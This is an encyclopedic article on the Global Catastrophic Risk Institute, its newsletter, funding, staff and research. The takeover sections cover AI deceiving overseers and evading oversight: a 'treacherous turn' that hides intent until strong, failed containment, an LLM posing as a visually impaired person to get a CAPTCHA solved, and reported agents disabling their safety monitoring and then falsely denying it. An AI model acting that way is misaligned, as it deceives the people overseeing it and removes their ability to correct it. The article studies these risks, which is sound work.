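# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: Its Newsletter and Research

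## The institute, its newsletter and its readers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies threats to human civilization as a whole, including nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid collisions and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011, after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. GCRI describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and aims to connect scholarship with practice in government and industry. Baum is the executive director, and Barrett was director of research until 2024. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, followed by a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on climate change assessment. The team has always worked remotely.

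Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that significantly harms or destroys human civilization worldwide, though usage varies somewhat. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, Baum (2015) explained that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, so its use of the term is close to what others call "existential risk". Much of GCRI's research concerns forms of AI that do not yet exist or whose existence is disputed. An AI system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can reason about many different kinds of subject, and as artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it is much more intelligent than humans. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind today's chatbots, is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply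 to users.

Many specialists work on one hazard, but GCRI works across hazards, partly because it does not want to assume in advance where the best opportunities lie, as it explained in its plans for 2019. The risks also interact. For example, nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but a program to build and keep them could make violent conflict more likely. Someone who studied only asteroids would have little reason to count the second effect. Somebody therefore ought to make such comparisons, but a handful of people may not be able to make them well. GCRI conceded in the same plans that it could work on only some of the risks.

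### The newsletter and the other publications

For most of its history, GCRI told its followers about this work by email. For example, it sent out the May 2014 issue on May 13 and posted it on its website with a link for new subscribers. An issue usually begins "Dear friends", followed by a letter from Baum on a single theme and then short news items on papers, talks, press appearances and staff. Some issues contain only the news items.

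GCRI's *January Newsletter* of 2018 is typical of its research-focused issues. In his letter, Baum announced a special issue of the journal *Informatica* on superintelligence, which two GCRI affiliates helped edit. He highlighted a paper by Barrett, himself and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that applied ASI-PATH, a model of how artificial superintelligence could cause catastrophe, to a disagreement between the AI thinkers Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. The other main item was that month's false missile alarm in Hawaii.

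GCRI's *January Newsletter* (2021) opened with the attack on the US Capitol, which Baum tied to global catastrophic risk in two ways: through visions of worldwide genocide against non-white people, and through disinformation that also undermines the governance of climate change and COVID-19. The headline also mentioned a new survey of AGI projects. GCRI's June 2021 letter presented two papers on AI ethics, one of which found that the field pays little attention to nonhumans. Baum's *March Newsletter* (2022) contains only one paragraph on the Russian invasion of Ukraine, notices of two articles he had written about it, and a link to GCRI's comments on the US government's plan for AI research.

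The newsletters are a good record of what GCRI did and when, and of how Baum thinks. In the *October Newsletter* of 2018, for instance, he compared debates about AI risk with those about global warming, saying that highly profitable industries drive both risks to a large extent. But GCRI also uses the newsletter to promote its work, so readers have to judge the research from the papers themselves. In March 2018, for example, GCRI introduced its paper on the probability of nuclear war as "the most detailed accounting" yet available.

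GCRI's papers in journals such as *Risk Analysis* and *Futures* go through peer review, in which outside specialists judge a manuscript before the journal accepts it. GCRI publishes its technical reports itself, without peer review. These include the surveys of AGI projects, two models of nuclear war and a survey of scientists, *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They can be long and careful (the first AGI survey ran to 99 pages), but readers have to check them themselves. Blog posts, commentaries and newsletters are not peer reviewed either. The annual reports are GCRI's own account of its year, with plans and, in some years, a budget.

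Those annual reports list nearly everything together under "publications", so their totals include more than research papers. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists nine. Three are research papers in journals. The rest are a book chapter, a book review, two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and articles for BBC Future and for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists only five, but four of them are journal papers.

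Even a journal paper may have had a sympathetic editor. Baum's *Updates* (2026), a dated log of his work, records that three of his 2015 papers were for a special issue of *Futures* that he co-edited. Yampolskiy likewise co-edited the *Informatica* issue that carried the ASI-PATH paper. Journals commonly assign a guest editor's own manuscript to someone else, so none of this is evidence of lax review. But it makes the number of journal papers an imperfect measure of how much independent review the work has received.

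### Staff and money

Since July 2013 GCRI has been a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a Los Angeles organization that lends its tax-exempt status to about a hundred projects. GCRI has never been a separate charity. Its early funding came in small amounts for specific purposes. In 2015 Barrett and Baum won a grant to study safe ways of developing ASI. The Future of Life Institute administered the grant with funds from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2016 a donation from Pattern, an AI company, paid for a director of communications, Robert de Neufville. By February 2017 GCRI was reporting "only limited success" at raising funds, with enough to stay open but too little to work at full capacity.

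In December 2018 GCRI announced that it might be at a turning point and wanted to scale up, which it did for a while. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, gave it $60,000 in 2019, and that December GCRI announced a $250,000 donation for work on AI in 2020. It began hiring the next month. The fund kept giving, and EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the fund's total support at nearly $450,000 by June 2022. At the end of 2022 GCRI reported an annual budget of about $350,000 and reserves that would last until early 2024.

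Much of this money was given for work on a particular subject. All nine publications in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) are about AI, although the institute exists to study across different risks. GCRI attributed this focus to funding from the donor Gordon Irlam.

The core team peaked at five in 2021-2022 and then shrank. De Neufville left in December 2021. The ethicist Andrea Owe and the deputy director, McKenna Fitzgerald, left about a year later, which reduced the team to its two founders. In late 2024 Barrett took a post at the US Department of Homeland Security that prevented him from staying on as director of research. He remains a senior advisor, but Baum ended 2024 as the only member of the core team.

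A general loss of interest in the subject cannot explain this, because the research field has grown considerably over two decades, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). Baum's explanation, in the 2024 annual report, was that GCRI had faced "a siloed environment" more interested in specific risks than in its cross-risk agenda. He nonetheless took full responsibility for the institute's size and wrote that GCRI could have done a lot differently, but he did not name the mistakes.

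The earlier reports give some support to both halves of that account. The AI-heavy output of 2021 fits the complaint about silos. On the other hand, GCRI said at the end of 2022 that it was not seeking money to expand the team, even though one of its staff was already about to leave. Apart from Barrett, the departing staff left for unspecified "other" or "new" activities, so it is hard to tell how far money was the cause.

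Baum considered closing the institute but decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent group working across the risks, and because working on one risk at a time can reduce that risk while increasing another. He is the only member of the core team, but he still collaborates with others. Baum (2026) lists a March 2026 symposium on world peace, with articles by several outside experts, and an August 2026 report on militaries that he wrote with four colleagues.

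### From email to public commentary

GCRI had begun to rethink its audience before its team shrank. GCRI's *December Newsletter* (2022) reviewed a year of war in Ukraine, extreme weather, new AI systems and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of the field. Journalists now had questions about catastrophe, and GCRI saw few people in the field who were engaging the public. In its 2022 annual report, GCRI said it had made no definitive decisions but expected outreach to take up a much larger share of its work. Baum was firmer in his January 2023 log, where he described a shift toward "public scholarship", meaning contributions to public and policy conversations. The first two pieces covered local issues, housing plans in New York and a proposed turnpike extension, from the angle of climate policy.

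After a quiet 2023, Baum spent 2024 mostly on repositioning the organization. This led to a new website, gcri.org, which opened in May 2025 with commentaries on democratic participation, AI risk, world peace and nuclear war scenarios in Ukraine. GCRI told visitors to the old site, gcrinstitute.org, that the site would probably go offline soon. In October 2025 Baum launched two YouTube channels, one for his personal views and one for the fundamentals of global catastrophic risk. By January 2026 he had added videos on housing costs, bailouts for AI companies and the climate effects of aircraft contrails.

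The newsletter appears to have lapsed. GCRI published ten issues in 2018 but only one in 2023. That issue, from August, invited readers to apply for advice or collaboration and is the latest on the old website. Posts there from 2024 until the move to the new site include papers, fellowships and an annual report, but no newsletter. It is unclear whether subscribers now receive anything by email from the new site.

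### Evidence of reach

Nobody outside GCRI can say how many people read the newsletter. The annual reports for 2022 and 2024 give no subscriber figures or citation counts, the usual measure for a research group, and Baum announced the YouTube channels without view counts. The remaining evidence of GCRI's reach is press coverage, official contacts and individual advising.

GCRI gets wide press coverage for so small an organization, though it comes in bursts. In May 2018 Baum published "Preventing an AI Apocalypse" with Project Syndicate, a service that supplies opinion articles to newspapers, and he lists eleven outlets that reprinted it, from Rwanda to Taiwan. In the fall of 2022 he drew on GCRI's earlier research to write long Twitter threads about the chance that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear. Coverage followed on Australian and British radio and in the *Miami Herald*, whose article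 the McClatchy chain distributed to 28 other newspapers. Such reprints show that editors found a piece usable, but these 28 reflect one editorial decision and should not count as separate signs of interest. The coverage of the COVID-19 survey by *Science* and Deutsche Welle in 2024 is better evidence that journalists noticed the research itself.

GCRI has mostly dealt with government by providing expert input. In 2014 Baum spoke at the United Nations to experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council. In 2019 GCRI took on Jared Brown, who had recently left the Congressional Research Service, as special advisor for government affairs. Baum and Owe joined a working group on AI governance at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that sets technical standards. Barrett led an effort to get catastrophic risk into the AI Risk Management Framework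 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, although he did so through positions at two Berkeley organizations. In 2023 the announcement of a bill in Congress, the Health Impacts of Nuclear War Act, quoted Baum. These activities show access to policymakers, but GCRI's annual reports do not identify any part of a law or standard that exists because of its advice.

The clearest numbers concern the Advising and Collaboration Program, which GCRI has run since 2019 for anyone who wants to enter the field. In 2021, its largest round up to then, the program drew 96 inquiries. GCRI spoke with 81 of those people and made 44 introductions to professional contacts. Eight of the twelve collaborators GCRI named as fellows in 2021 had come through that year's program, and four participants were to present research at the Society for Risk Analysis. GCRI spoke with 54 people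 in 2022 and 23 in 2024, so the program shrank along with the staff.

There is little outside assessment of GCRI. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a comparison meant to help donors, gives GCRI its own section alongside better-known groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The charity evaluator GiveWell also interviewed Baum, but to consult him about the field rather than to rate GCRI. *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013) covers the likelihood of catastrophes and the organizations that work across them.

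### The series on democracy

Most of these channels reach officials, journalists or aspiring professionals. Since 2025 Baum has come to doubt this approach. In 2017 GCRI had defended being a think tank rather than a direct-action group, arguing that a little well-designed research does much to improve decisions. The GCRI Series on Democracy and Global Catastrophic Risk, which began in April 2025 and had seven articles by July 2026, explains why such research may not be enough.

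In his July 2026 summary, Baum names extreme catastrophe and the loss of democracy as two fundamental threats to the United States. He started the research out of concern about the 2024 election and the Trump administration. He still considers the administration a major problem, but traces much of the trouble to around the 1970s, when American political culture began to grow more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and corruption, and less interested in civic participation and government solutions.

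He argues that experts like himself have added to the damage by supplying politically neutral analysis directly to officials. However good the analysis, this leaves ordinary citizens out of policymaking and does nothing to build the organized public strength that a country needs when its officials go wrong. He proposes that experts help organize and mobilize citizens, who can then elect better politicians, press them for better policies and help carry those policies out.

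Each article addresses part of this case. The first, from April 2025, discussed the historical decline of public participation and Baum's own "uncomfortable role" in it. Others examine government procedure, political corruption and the research finding that many Americans regard the status quo as already catastrophic. A February 2026 article describes the New Deal and neoliberalism as successive political orders and proposes "democratic welfarism" as the next. The two from summer 2026 cover the track record of policy advocacy with and without citizen participation, and how citizens build political power. The articles are commentaries published on GCRI's own website, so they have not been peer reviewed by a journal.

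Baum's historical examples vary in strength. He credits the citizens' movement for nuclear arms control in the 1980s with helping to end the Cold War, and suggests that it may have prevented a large nuclear war. There are other explanations for the end of the Cold War, above all the change of leadership in Moscow, and the second claim is nearly impossible to test. The climate example allows a closer comparison. By his account, advocates in the 2010s fell short with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded after they engaged the grassroots, though other things also changed between the two attempts.

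Baum also gives a counterexample, citizen opposition to nuclear power, which he thinks has been harmful because it rests on misperceptions of the risks of different energy sources. Someone has to correct such mistakes, and Baum accepts that technical expertise should inform what citizens fight for. Experts would therefore keep much of their influence under his proposal, but they would exercise it in public, where people can argue back.

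GCRI's status limits how far it can act on the proposal. After the Capitol riot, GCRI reviewed its position on party politics and concluded that nonpartisanship remained important, partly because taking sides can make outreach less effective. US tax law also forbids charities of the kind that sponsors GCRI to campaign for or against candidates, so the institute can study and encourage civic organizing but cannot itself work to elect the better politicians Baum wants.

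## Surveys of AGI projects and models of AI takeover

Much of GCRI's AI research consists of surveys of who is trying to build AGI and models of how an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The early models dealt with purely hypothetical systems, but by 2024 the work had extended to chatbots that people already use.

### Counting AGI projects

Earlier surveys of AGI research compared technical designs and picked out notable examples. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was an attempt to list every active project and record what a policymaker would want to know about each. It identified 45 projects. The follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), identified 72.

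The number of AGI projects matters because they may race each other. A game-theory analysis by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the danger rises with the number of competing projects, since each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The danger also rises when projects are similarly capable or care a great deal about whose AGI wins.

To find projects, the GCRI researchers read the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, searched the web and followed up older technical surveys. In 2020 they added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers. They counted a project if it was working toward AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, whatever it called that goal, and if there was public evidence that it had been active in the previous three years. Projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique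 behind LLMs, counted only if they explicitly aimed at AGI, because there were too many others to examine one by one.

The researchers then coded seven attributes: type of institution, availability of the source code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. They listed profit as a company's goal only if the company said so, which few did. They used a looser rule for military connections, counting even a grant for basic research.

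Most of the apparent growth from 45 projects to 72 comes from better search methods. Using these methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects had existed in 2017: the original 45, another 24 that were still active in 2020, and one that had since stopped. Thirteen of the 70 were inactive by 2020 and 15 new ones had appeared, a net gain of two. The real gain may have been somewhat larger. Six of the rediscovered projects had no public presence in 2017, and the 2020 survey may have missed a similar number for the same reason.

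| | 2017, first count | 2017, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The revised column matters most for private companies. Their projects seem to have more than tripled, mostly because of where the researchers looked. Of the 29 private-company projects new to the 2020 survey, 19 came from Crunchbase or GitHub. The number of academic projects did fall, mostly because their leaders retired or moved on.

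Of the 72 projects in 2020, 32 had their lead institution in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. Six operated in both the United States and China. Benefiting humanity was a stated goal of more than half the projects, and advancing knowledge was the next most common goal. Most did no work on safety, and some openly dismissed concerns about it. Academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge and did not work on safety. One group of companies combined humanitarian goals with active safety work, but many smaller companies did no safety work.

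Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, but the evidence for this is thin. Nine projects had military connections, two had none, and the researchers could not tell for the other 61. They also acknowledged that a secret program would not show up in public sources.

Both surveys are now historical records. A count by the same rules today would list OpenAI and a hobbyist on GitHub as one project each. The largest size category started at about 50 full-time staff, and the researchers recognized that computing power was part of a project's capacity but had no good way to measure it. The rule on deep learning is a bigger problem because it would exclude a company that built one of the world's most capable LLMs but never said it was aiming for AGI.

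### ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) examines a scenario already prominent in the literature. In it, humans build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, each improved version builds a better one, and the resulting artificial superintelligence (ASI) takes control of the world and causes a catastrophe.

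They laid this out as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear power plants and that GCRI also used for nuclear war. A fault tree starts at the top with the unwanted outcome and works down to the events that could cause it. If an AND gate joins several events, all of them must happen, and if an OR gate joins them, any one is enough.

At the top of ASI-PATH is the catastrophe. It requires that the ASI gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, AND that it then act unsafely. Each of these has three conditions of its own:

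- For the ASI to gain control, superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, humans must build a seed AI, and containment must fail.
- For it to act unsafely, humans must fail to make its goals safe, the AI must not make them safe by itself, and nothing must deter it.

AND gates join all six conditions, so blocking any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Lower levels also have OR gates, such as the one for a seed AI, which could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain. The brain copy has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. The containment branch covers limits on self-improvement and on what a finished ASI could affect, but a very fast takeoff would leave people no time to step in.

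An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose two routes to a seed AI have a 30% and a 20% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. Suppose also that containment has a 50% chance of failing and the AI's goals have a 50% chance of being unsafe. If these are independent too, and we ignore the other conditions, the chance of catastrophe is 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11%. But a careless developer might well fail at both containment and goals. If the two failures always occurred together, the chance of catastrophe would be 22%.

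Barrett and Baum marked some gates in their model "AND/OR?" because they did not know whether one good measure would be enough to make an AI's goals safe or whether every measure would have to work. If two independent measures each had a hypothetical 30% chance of failing, the goals would be unsafe 9% of the time under an AND gate, where both must fail, and 51% of the time under an OR gate, where one failure is enough.

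The model includes no probabilities, because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. It does show where five interventions would act: setting up review boards for risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the model in a discussion of how views on catastrophic risk lead to different recommendations.

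ASI-PATH covers only catastrophes that involve self-improving AI. It excludes the loss of human control as such because Barrett and Baum assumed that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe. They called this assumption contestable and did not commit themselves to it.

### Bostrom against Goertzel

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) was the first attempt to put numbers into the tree. It used the tree to study a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the risk widely known, and Ben Goertzel, who led two of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey. The paper matched three points of disagreement to three of the tree's six conditions.

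The dispute over containment is about whether people could spot a dangerous AI in time. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being shut down, and turns against people once it is strong enough. Goertzel replied that sustained deception is hard, so an AI of middling intelligence would give itself away before it reached that point. If he is right, containment is less likely to fail. Baum and colleagues named Goertzel's view the "sordid stumble".

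They also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI acceptable values. Bostrom thought human values are so complex that a simple and dangerous goal is easier to program. Goertzel thought the task was harder than most learning problems, but not extraordinarily so, because AI keeps getting better at learning complex things. Baum and colleagues supported Goertzel's side by arguing that good values may be easier to achieve than the ability to conquer the world, since nearly every human has tolerable values and almost none could conquer the world. But they granted that an AI's mind might not resemble a human one.

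Finally, an AI might improve its own values. Bostrom expected it to protect whatever goals it had, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on universal values such as joy and growth, but he accepted that these values might allow things people would find abhorrent. If an AI's values can change, one that started with good values could also drift away from them.

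Because AND gates join the six conditions, Baum and colleagues multiplied the conditions' probabilities: P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6. They set the probabilities of the three undisputed conditions to 1 for convenience, so the result is not an estimate of the overall risk. They also said that their numbers for the two men were illustrative and lacked rigorous support.

The exercise nonetheless shows how disagreements compound. If, again with invented numbers, a pessimist puts each of the three disputed probabilities at 90% and an optimist puts each at 30%, they differ by a factor of three on each point, but their results, 73% and 2.7%, differ by a factor of 27. Someone who trusts both equally gets 38% by averaging their results and 22% by averaging their inputs. The authors found that the treatment of expert disagreement can greatly change the risk estimate, and that the best strength of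 AI confinement depends on the balance between two of the disputed points: how well people can evaluate an AI's values and how well they can instill good ones.

### Takeover by large language models

After ChatGPT was released, people began to worry about AI systems that already existed. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum 2024) examined whether LLMs had the characteristics that a takeover might require. It considered two kinds of takeover. In one, a single system rapidly becomes dominant. In the other, which ASI-PATH does not include, people gradually hand over the economy to a network of systems until they can no longer take it back.

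Baum drew six capabilities from Bostrom's book and added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic. He stressed that the list might be neither necessary nor sufficient. His formula is:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

Here R is the risk of takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI can take over, and P_K is the probability that an AI that can take over would do so with catastrophic results. Baum did not specify how the six capabilities combine, because they depend on one another. For example, an AI can use manipulation to hack, or profits to pay for research.

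| Characteristic | What the AI would do | Baum's finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Intelligence amplification | Increase its own cognitive abilities | Large gap; worked only in narrow domains |
| C2 Strategizing | Plan for distant goals against intelligent opposition | Large gap; failed at basic planning |
| C3 Social manipulation | Get people and institutions to help it | Substantial promise, but with serious flaws |
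| C4 Hacking | Exploit security flaws for its own ends | Large gap; a tool for human hackers |
| C5 Technology research | Create technologies to overcome humans | Large gap; a tool for human scientists |
| C6 Economic productivity | Earn money or automate the economy | Substantial promise, but not for the whole economy |
| C7 Dangerous goals | Pursue goals that lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unsettled |

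The evidence behind these findings is uneven. On strategizing, which Baum thought was perhaps the most important capability, he cited GPT-4's trouble writing sentences that still make sense with their words reversed. On manipulation, he cited a murder game in which more advanced models were better at fooling the other players, and an incident in which an LLM claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. On research, he noted that Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days because it made up science.

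Baum concluded that P_T was low, perhaps very low, for the LLMs of the time. He did not put it at zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities, the list of requirements might be wrong, and a model might hide what it can do.

Baum reached no such conclusion about goals. An LLM's goal is to pick the best next piece of text, and in principle it could do this better by seizing the world's computers, after which it would have no need for humans. But an LLM that only recognizes patterns in text might have no concept of a world to seize. Baum found this little reassurance, because a model with so little awareness probably could not take over anyway, and one that could might well have dangerous goals.

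Baum writes on his website that LLMs "fell short across all seven" characteristics, but the paper supports this for only six of them. GCRI's web summary, also titled *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, is closer to the paper. It reports gaps in the six capabilities and gives no finding on goals.

Baum thought the risk from future LLMs was low but very uncertain, because experts disagree about whether deep learning has fundamental limits. He suggested that systems combining LLMs with other kinds of AI might be more dangerous. He therefore recommended watching for growth in the listed capabilities and keeping in reserve more aggressive measures, such as a halt to research. Extreme steps have their own dangers; a worldwide ban enforced by airstrikes on data centers, for instance, could raise the risk of nuclear war.

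### The warning signs in late 2026

Applying Baum's test to later evidence gives a different picture from the one in 2024. The comparison that follows is not his.

The clearest warning sign in the paper concerns C1. Baum wrote that it would be "a much bigger concern" if existing LLMs did most of the research at the frontier of LLM development. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That is less than half, people supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But Baum wanted someone to watch for this kind of rapid rise. A model can also lead some of the work without having the best ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as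 good as a recent human one, and they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain.

GPT-4's trouble with reversed sentences is now weak evidence about planning. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a human two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. But these tasks do not involve an intelligent opponent, and dealing with one is the harder part of C2.

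Hacking skills have grown as well. *BISI's International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from 10% in early 2024. The change in autonomy matters more for takeover, because Baum had discounted C4 on the grounds that LLMs were tools in human hands. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The episode looks like Goertzel's sordid stumble, since people caught the agents, but the number of undetected cases is unknown.

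None of this shows that takeover is close. The evaluation group METR (October 2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, the reason Baum also gave in 2024. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Baum had advised against more aggressive measures "unless and until" warning signs appeared. Some have now appeared, so his 2024 findings are no longer enough to settle the question.

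### Baum's commentaries and the case against waiting

Baum has continued to write commentaries on the subject. In April 2025 he noted how sharply experts disagreed and explained his own skepticism with the "bags of heuristics" theory of LLMs. On this theory, a model is a huge collection of narrow rules of thumb with no general understanding of the world. It would do well on familiar problems but poorly on very unfamiliar ones, such as taking over the world.

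Results in mathematics have since made a strong version of the theory harder to defend. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. Defenders can reply that a large enough bag of heuristics might work for mathematics, where a computer can check each step, and still fail in politics and war, which are messier. But that makes the theory less reassuring about what the next models will be unable to do.

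In an April 2026 commentary, Baum described the past year's progress as mixed and proposed a strategy suited to the difficult politics of the US. The July 2026 commentary covered recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. That month, Baum still considered an imminent AI takeover unlikely, though with "some worrying uncertainty".

Others think the danger is much greater. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports tentative estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts the risk of takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly its present effort, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. These are personal judgments, no more rigorous than the numbers in the Bostrom-Goertzel paper, but if they are even roughly right, waiting for clearer signs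 would be a serious mistake.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change the world slowly, as earlier technologies did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. It also objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority. Baum does not dismiss takeover in that way, but the point about speed applies to his plan too, because it works only if governments have enough time to act between a clear warning and a catastrophe. ASI-PATH itself includes takeoffs too fast for anyone to intervene.

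Baum saw part of this problem, and wrote that governance has to act in advance because a takeover would probably be irreversible. But he did not say how large a change in any of the seven characteristics should trigger stronger measures. Two people who accept his framework could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic's 26% justifies stronger measures.

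## Proposals for AI governance and ethics

In much of its work on AI governance, GCRI looks for measures that people may agree are worth taking even if they disagree about when takeover risk justifies drastic action. Its papers on AI ethics are about what values an AI should follow, and whose.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

By the mid-2010s, AI experts had split into two camps. One worried about existing systems, such as biased software for assessing criminals, and the other about superintelligence. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody has to choose between these concerns, because some actions address both. He developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), where he called the camps "presentists" and "futurists".

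Baum thought the two camps started from different places. Many futurists start from ethics. If all lives count equally, then future lives count too, and there could be far more of them, so these futurists look for whatever could change the distant future. Presentists start from the technology in front of them and often regard talk of distant machines as untestable. Baum proposed to draw the line elsewhere, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists from both camps could then work together on three things:

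- **Norms.** If AI researchers come to see benefiting society as part of their job, the norm may survive until today's long-term AI arrives.
- **Technical research.** Some safety problems occur in weak and strong systems alike. Baum's example was a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm, which people in both camps praised.
- **Policy.** Governments that regulate present AI acquire expertise and institutions that they will need later.

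Baum advised emphasizing the near term in practice, since most researchers and officials care more about it. Others have also tried to connect near- and long-term concerns. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect a mistake, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted a clearer account of research priorities than the two labels allow. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

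The Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford made the best-known objection in 2016, when she wrote that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) made the related argument that AI is an incremental step in the growing role of math and data in modern life.

Baum replied by rewriting Crawford's paragraph. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph, and discrimination, unsafe cars and a possible existential threat are all serious issues. Baum thus answers Crawford on goals but not on resources. Crawford had complained that superintelligence attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and money spent on it can't go to the other issues.

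The evidence on public attention favors Baum. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people and found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make them less concerned about its immediate harms. But the experiments measured opinion, not the decisions of funders or legislators.

The measures overlap only in part, even with goodwill on both sides. A cap on the computing power used to train AI would do little about biased software, and an audit for racial bias would probably not reveal an AI that was hiding its goals. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), which Baum co-authored, acknowledged that certification programs may sometimes have to favor either near-term or long-term issues. Baum's reconciliation works best for general preparation, such as training officials, and worst for the drastic measures that a takeover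 threat might require.

### Doubt, hype and lobbying

In 2018 Baum also published two papers on the public debate about superintelligence. GCRI's newsletter presented the first as covering the problem and the second as covering solutions. In the first, Baum asked whether AI companies might copy the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unresolved and that governments therefore should not regulate. Cigarette makers could achieve their aim by prolonging the scientific argument, even without winning it. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum distinguished this tactic from honest skepticism and took no side on whether the skeptics of superintelligence were right.

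Baum thought the strategy would work especially well for AI, for several reasons. Many experts on AI risk also build AI, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco also studied its effects on health. Computer scientists have been wary of grand predictions since earlier ones failed and the field lost funding, so a company would find plenty of sincere skeptics to quote. The uncertainty is hard to resolve, because testing a superintelligence could itself be catastrophic. Companies such as Google and Facebook also run the services where many people get their information. But in 2018 Baum saw only hints of such a campaign.

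In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum surveyed the remedies and preferred preventing false claims to correcting them, because false beliefs persist. In early experiments, people heard a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

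Baum proposed preventing misinformation by educating prominent voices, damaging the reputations of people who mislead, mobilizing against companies that do so, steering the media toward open questions, and creating legal requirements. An experiment supported the reputational approach. US state legislators who were randomly chosen to receive a warning that fact checkers could harm their reputations became less likely to make false statements. Baum expected less from the law, since the US case against the tobacco companies came after decades of deception and ran from 1999 to 2009.

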